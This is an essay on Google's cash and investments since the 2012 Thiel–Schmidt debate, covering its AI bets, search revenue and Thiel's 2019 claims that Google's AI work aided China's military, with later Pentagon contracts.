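Other readers thought Google was saving for something it couldn't yet identify. A commenter on Econlib said the cash gave Google the option to pay for large, irregular expenses, which technology companies might need because lenders were wary of them. Another, on Marginal Revolution, said his own technology company had started saving so that it could run experiments lasting two to four years without interference from banks. Google did eventually have a large expense, but lenders were eager, and one of Alphabet's outstanding bonds is not due until 2126.

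### Where the money went

Google's cash kept growing after the debate, to $64.4 billion at the end of 2014 and $69.8 billion by the middle of 2015, according to Google (2015). Its best investments hardly reduced the total. In 2013 it paid $44 million for a three-person company that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two of his students. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London AI company that Thiel had backed early, for a reported $400 million to $650 million, or about 1% of its cash. DeepMind later built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

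Google also invested about $900 million in the rocket company SpaceX in 2015. Thiel's own firm, Founders Fund, had invested in 2008, so Google was following it into physical technology. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet recorded gains of $136 billion on its shareholdings, mainly in SpaceX and one private company. Those gains are about three times the cash pile that Thiel complained about, so there had been good ideas to invest in, although some of the best came from outside Google.

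Most of the surplus went to shareholders. Alphabet began buying back its own shares in 2015 and had spent about $300 billion on them by the end of 2024, compared with about $285 billion on research and $245 billion on capital projects over the same ten years. Some of the buybacks only offset the shares it gave to employees, but Thiel's argument holds up well here, because a company that spends more on its own shares than on research has more money than it has ideas for using.

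Thiel's prediction about dividends has not held up. Alphabet announced its first dividend in April 2024, at 20 cents a share, and its share price rose by about 10% the next day. Investors did not take the dividend as an admission that the company had run out of ideas. According to its accounts, Alphabet has kept paying dividends while spending far more on AI than it did at the time of the debate.

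| Billions of dollars | First half of 2012 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 22.9 | 229.7 | 10 times |
| Cash from operations | 7.9 | 84.9 | 11 times |
| Research and development | 3.0 | 35.3 | 12 times |
| Capital spending | 1.4 | 80.6 | 58 times |
| Cash pile on 30 June | 43.1 | 242.5 | 6 times |

Google's research spending has grown roughly in line with revenue, while its capital spending has grown almost six times as fast. Google spent about a sixth of the cash from its operations on capital projects in 2012 and 95% in 2026.

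The cash pile has grown too, but for different reasons. In the first half of 2026 Alphabet raised $56 billion in debt and almost $50 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway. Much of the remaining increase seems to come from a rise in the value of shares it already owned, since it spent only about $10 billion more on marketable securities than it received from them. Now that it had a use for its money, Alphabet bought back none of its own stock, compared with $28 billion in the same months of 2025.

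In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion, or 121% of its cash from operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its planned spending for the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to around $200 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet also has spending commitments of $1.08 trillion that stretch past 2031.

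A company can reinvest all its profits in a bad idea, so reinvesting them doesn't prove that it has vision, as the praise of Amazon implied it did. By that standard, Alphabet now has as much vision as any company in the world, yet it warns investors that its spending may not earn an adequate return. Nearly all of this money is going into one idea, AI, and the $200 billion will look like a foolish investment if AI is less profitable than Alphabet expects.

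### The bet on search

For ten years nobody came up with a better search technology. Then in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answered many questions directly instead of returning a list of links. It relied on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Google had built similar chatbots but held them back, partly because they made mistakes and partly because search was so profitable. In February 2023 Google hurried out a rival, Bard, but an advertisement for it contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Thiel's warning looked very good at that point, because Google had invented the technology that threatened it and had left another company to turn it into a popular product.

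Google recovered, and has now replaced much of the technology that Thiel thought its investors were counting on. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes Google's AI summaries and its conversational AI Mode as parts of "one seamless search experience". In June 2026 Alphabet sold shares at about $355, roughly 24 times their split-adjusted price at the time of the debate. Investors had been betting on Google's hold over its customers, which could survive a change in the technology.

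That hold came from payments as well as invention. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, in part by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021, not much less than the $31.6 billion it spent on research that year. Thiel had told Schmidt on stage that a monopoly was legal as long as the company didn't abuse it.

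Search now brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that search revenue rose 12% in a year to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, while cloud computing revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. The number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, but search revenue was growing more slowly than in the first quarter, when it rose 19% according to James Sharp's *Alphabet Announces First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), or the second, when it rose 17%. One possible reason is that people who get a full answer from an AI have less need to click on an advertisement.

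Google's Gemini app is now among the most popular chatbots in the world. It has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models Google released that autumn, reached first place on an independent index of AI models, though Anthropic overtook it within two weeks.

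## Did the debate foreshadow Thiel's later attacks on Google's AI work?

The debate foreshadowed Thiel's later attacks only in part. In 2019 he repeated several of his complaints from Aspen, including that Google exaggerated its achievements and invented too little. He also accused it of helping China's military, which was new and hard to reconcile with some of what he had said in 2012. He made these attacks in a July speech, an August newspaper essay and a November lecture. Thiel mentions neither Schmidt nor the debate in the essay or the lecture, so the link to 2012 is an outside comparison rather than his own account of how his views developed.

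### The Star Trek computer

Thiel gave the speech, "The Star Trek Computer Is Not Enough", on 14 July 2019 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with the missing flying cars and moved on to Google's plan for a computer that could answer any question, like the one in *Star Trek*. Schmidt had promised his Aspen audience something very similar, the "perfect buddy". Thiel still thought that better computers could not make up for the lack of progress elsewhere.

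Then he turned to DeepMind. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said people should think of its kind of AI as a potential "military weapon". The South China Morning Post quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley had been "a lot more dishonest about that" than nuclear physicists were in the 1940s. He ended with three questions for Google, which Fox Business' *Google denies Peter Thiel's allegation of 'treasonous' links to China* quotes at length:

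1. How many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated its "Manhattan Project for AI"?
2. Did its senior managers believe that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them?
3. Was that why Google had made the "seemingly treasonous decision" to work with China's military and not America's, on the reasoning that China would steal the technology anyway?

The third question assumes that Google was working with the Chinese military, which is what Thiel needed to prove. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask the questions "in a not excessively gentle manner", according to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts*. In Aspen he had called himself a libertarian and blamed government for outlawing technology. The libertarian magazine Reason noted that in his speech attacking Google he neither criticized government spending nor praised free markets.

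### "A military technology"

Thiel (2019) gave his reasons in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the New York Times on 1 August. He accepted that AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, but he thought armies would benefit first. He had fairly mundane uses in mind, such as computer vision, data analysis and cyberwarfare. He based his case against Google on two decisions.

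Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Its executives had been enthusiastic at first, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. But thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, and cited them when it declined to compete for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

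The other decision was to open an AI lab in Beijing in 2017. Fei-Fei Li, the executive in charge, said that AI and its benefits "have no borders". Thiel found this strange because China had put a border around its internet.

Thiel thought the lab was dangerous because of civil-military fusion, China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. He exaggerated in claiming that the Communist Party's constitution "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the army. The party added the policy to its constitution in 2017, but as one item in a list of national strategies, with no order to share all research. The risk was still real, because a Chinese university or company would find it hard to refuse the army's requests. Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military, told IEEE Spectrum that two of Google's current and potential partners, Fudan and Tsinghua universities,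 were committed to the policy.

Thiel began the essay by recalling that he was one of DeepMind's first investors in 2010, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis called it a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Thiel took that for "figurative grandiosity". The investment makes his performance in Aspen look odd, because when he told Schmidt that Google had no ideas worth paying for, he already had a stake in a company that Google would buy eighteen months later. He doesn't mention the stake in the transcript. The sale also gave Google what Thiel later called a weapon, which he and DeepMind's other early backers had funded.

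### "Google propaganda"

Thiel returned to his older complaint in his *2019 Wriston Lecture* (Thiel, 2019), which he gave on 13 November at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. When an audience member asked about robots replacing workers, Thiel replied that the questioner had "bought the Google propaganda hook, line, and sinker". He said that unemployment was only 3.5% and productivity growth was still weak, so there was no sign of runaway automation in the data.

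Thiel suspected that automation had slowed. Machines had already taken over most farm work and much factory work, so jobs that were hard to automate, such as nursing and teaching kindergarten, made up a growing share of the economy. Economists call a closely related effect Baumol's cost disease. This explanation is quite different from the one he gave in Aspen, which blamed government restrictions.

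Thiel thought people resented the big technology companies because they had "not innovated enough". The best thing on Google's list was the self-driving car, which the company had been promising for ten years, and he considered it a smaller advance than the move from horses to cars.

Thiel also called AI "Leninist". He said its main use was to collect large amounts of data about people, perhaps until a government knew them better than they knew themselves. He said this could make communism workable, at least as a way of keeping political control. He added that AI was "literally communist" because China loved it and hated cryptocurrency. That is a poor argument, since plenty of democratic governments love AI too. His description of AI also fits the software that his company Palantir sells to governments. In similar remarks to the Hoover Institution, he spoke of "more powerful Leninist controls"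 but thought there was "a lot of propaganda" about AI.

### What had changed since Aspen

Much of this repeated what Thiel had said in 2012. He had joked then that Schmidt was Google's minister of propaganda, and by 2019 he was using "propaganda" seriously to describe the belief that technology was advancing rapidly. In Aspen he said Google's people often liked computers more than people, and he returned to that theme in the Star Trek speech. In the essay he added that, to avoid responsibility for its own country, Google talked about improving the lives of as many people as possible. He also repeated his claim that wages had been flat since the 1970s.

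But Thiel now blamed globalization for the flat wages. In Aspen, according to Barnett, he had called globalization "a good trend" that would make China and India better places. In the essay he wrote that trade deficits had taken jobs and bargaining power from the median worker, and that America had transferred its industrial base to a rival. He did not say why he had left out regulation and expensive energy, which he had mainly blamed in 2012.

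Thiel's description of China had changed less than his opinion of it. The copying he described in Aspen was harmless when the only question was how quickly poor countries could become richer. But if AI is a weapon, China's ability to copy is a threat, and an American lab in Beijing makes copying easier. Thiel never put it this way, but this is the closest connection between the two sets of arguments.

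### Could Google have too few ideas and also a weapon?

Thiel complained in 2012 that Google did too little, and in 2019 that it had something dangerous. These complaints could both be true. Thiel wrote that DeepMind was "not clearly any closer" to artificial general intelligence, a system that could rival people at all kinds of tasks, but that ordinary machine learning was already valuable to armies. For example, a program that spots trucks in drone footage may help win a battle while doing almost nothing for the median wage.

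But this defence weakens the charge of treason, because the more ordinary the technology was, the less Google had to give away. Google published much of its AI research and had released TensorFlow, its main machine-learning software, for free in 2015. Chinese companies were already among the best in the world at face recognition. The Beijing lab could have trained engineers who later worked for the army, but that is far less serious than handing over the plans for a bomb. If DeepMind really was a Manhattan Project, as Thiel suggested when he asked about spies, then Google had found an enormous idea to spend its money on, even though he described its AI as modest when he judged the company's progress.

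He also predicted that the first users of the new tools would be "generals rather than board game strategists". Business Insider India's *Peter Thiel said that AI is a 'military technology'* (2019) reports that experts thought this "way too pessimistic". Soldiers were early users of image recognition, through Maven, but the public had been using chatbots for three years by the time the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in December 2025.

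### Was Google helping China's military?

Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reports that Google called Thiel's allegations baseless in July and questioned his motives. Google had already said in March that it did not work with the Chinese military but did work with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare. When a Fox News host lightly pressed Thiel for evidence, he said he was just "asking questions", according to Axios' *A few questions for Peter Thiel* (2019).

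The best support for Thiel came from the Pentagon, four months before his speech. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee on 14 March that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then corrected himself and called it "more of a direct benefit". Senator Josh Hawley's office published the transcript in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019). Dunford was the country's most senior military officer and may have seen intelligence that the public had not.

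A week later he gave a much more general explanation. He said companies in China have to accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the military, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Calls on Google to Publicly Address Its Partnership with China* (2019). That argument applies to nearly every large American technology company, since Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft all had research centres in China. Google had also done more than most to stay out. It withdrew its search engine in 2010 rather than censor it, while Microsoft kept running a censored one, as Axios' *Thiel's Google charge opens new line of attack on tech* (2019) pointed out. Google later built a prototype of a censored search engine, Project Dragonfly, but confirmed in July 2019 that it had abandoned the project. Kania found no definitive public evidence that Google's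 work had directly helped the Chinese military, but she thought there was a real risk that it could. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity chief, told CNBC that Thiel was right to criticize Google, according to Proto Thema.

President Trump took both sides. In March he tweeted that Google was helping China's military, then met its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and said he was satisfied. On 16 July he called Thiel "a great and brilliant guy" and promised to "take a look". Engadget's *White House* reported that later that month Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said he and Trump had found nothing that raised concerns, and that Google's work in China was "very, very limited". The investigation can't have been thorough, since it took little more than a week and Mnuchin was about to negotiate a trade deal in Shanghai. But Trump's administration published nothing damaging about Google,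 even though he had good reason to do so after spending months accusing the company of bias against him.

When he criticized Google, Thiel was a director of Facebook, Google's main rival in advertising, and his company Palantir competed for the kind of government work that Google was turning down. Gizmodo responded to his essay by pointing to Palantir's work for American immigration authorities. In December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over Google's part of Project Maven, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Palantir thus gained from the decision Thiel had called shocking, though this doesn't make him wrong about China.

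### The argument about an arms race

Other critics objected to the idea that American companies were obliged to provide their AI to the Pentagon. Moore argued in *Trump's Techno-Nationalism* (2019) that this would make the United States more like China. The American case against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was that it acted as an agent of its government, and Thiel seemed to want Google to do the same. In the AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the institute, called the Chinese threat "a really convenient narrative" for technology companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

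Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, raises a different objection in CSET's *The Case for Slowing Down AI*, which is that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the military that puts AI to better use has the advantage. He noted that AI takes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre's view is compatible with Thiel's essay, because if adoption matters most, Google's refusal to help with Maven may have hurt the United States more than Google's Beijing lab helped China.

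### Google since 2019

The Beijing lab never became important. Pichai told a congressional hearing in July 2020 that Google's AI work in China amounted to a handful of people working on open-source projects. The lab's later history is less clear, but Google now does its leading AI research mainly in Britain and the United States.

Thiel's fear of spies now has more evidence behind it. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes his theft of thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for China's benefit. According to The Washington Times (2026), it was the first successful prosecution over the theft of AI technology by China. The case supports Thiel's suggestion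 that technology could be "stolen out the backdoor", but not his suggestion that managers were therefore letting it out of the front door. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, well after the speech, and Google was the victim. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) quotes a Google vice president thanking the jury.

The Pentagon half of Thiel's complaint is now out of date. In 2022 Google won a share of a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and a colleague explained the new policy by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Their position is quite close to what Thiel had demanded, although they did not credit him.

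In July 2025, Google and three other companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) obtained the documents through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The contracts cover prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four provide for the company and the military to share information. Google had mostly emphasized efficiency in its announcement.

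Google's Gemini was also the first model on GenAI.mil. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of daily users at 1.5 million in June 2026. That is more likely the number of people who had ever used the platform, because a month earlier the Pentagon had counted 1.3 million in total. Grok and ChatGPT joined at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 1 May, Google had also been among eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

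Some employees objected, as they had in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a researcher's attempt to stop the company from signing a deal that allowed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nearly all the senior people he approached declined to help. Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports two more departures in October. Google gave up Maven after the 2018 protests, but this time it has kept its agreements.

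### What Schmidt and Thiel say now

Schmidt did not treat Thiel as an enemy after Aspen. In November 2016, two days after Trump's election, he said, "I am a Peter Thiel fan" (Gandel, 2016, *Why Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Is a Fan of Peter Thiel*). Google's relations with the American military were also never as cold as Thiel claimed. When Dunford criticized Google in March 2019, Schmidt was both a director of Alphabet and head of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon.

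In 2012 Schmidt talked about China mainly as a success story. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a race spread through Washington. The people it names include Jason Matheny, who served on the commission with Schmidt and later worked in the White House. By 2020 Schmidt and Thiel both thought American technology companies should help their government stay ahead of China. But Thiel had asked the government to investigate Google, while Schmidt wanted it to spend more on research, much as he had argued in Aspen that it should spend more on education.

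Schmidt has since become warier of a race to build the most powerful AI. In March 2025 he and two co-authors argued against a government Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China might respond by sabotaging it. That August he wrote with Selina Xu that Americans were too focused on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. This is close to Thiel's 2019 argument that AI's mundane uses mattered most.

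Thiel seems to have said little about Google's AI since 2024. In his June 2025 interview with Douthat, he recalled introducing Hassabis to Elon Musk and said Hassabis had warned Musk that AI would be able to follow him to Mars. He now speaks most harshly about people who want to regulate AI, whom he connects with the Antichrist.

He is also less sure about China. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) records a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan in which Thiel complained about "the Silicon Valley propaganda story" but did not name Google. In 2019 he had said that AI suited communism, but he told Rogan that the Communist Party might hold AI back because even a modest chance of losing control could outweigh the extra power AI offered. He didn't fully believe this, but he thought it possible that China was "not even in the running".
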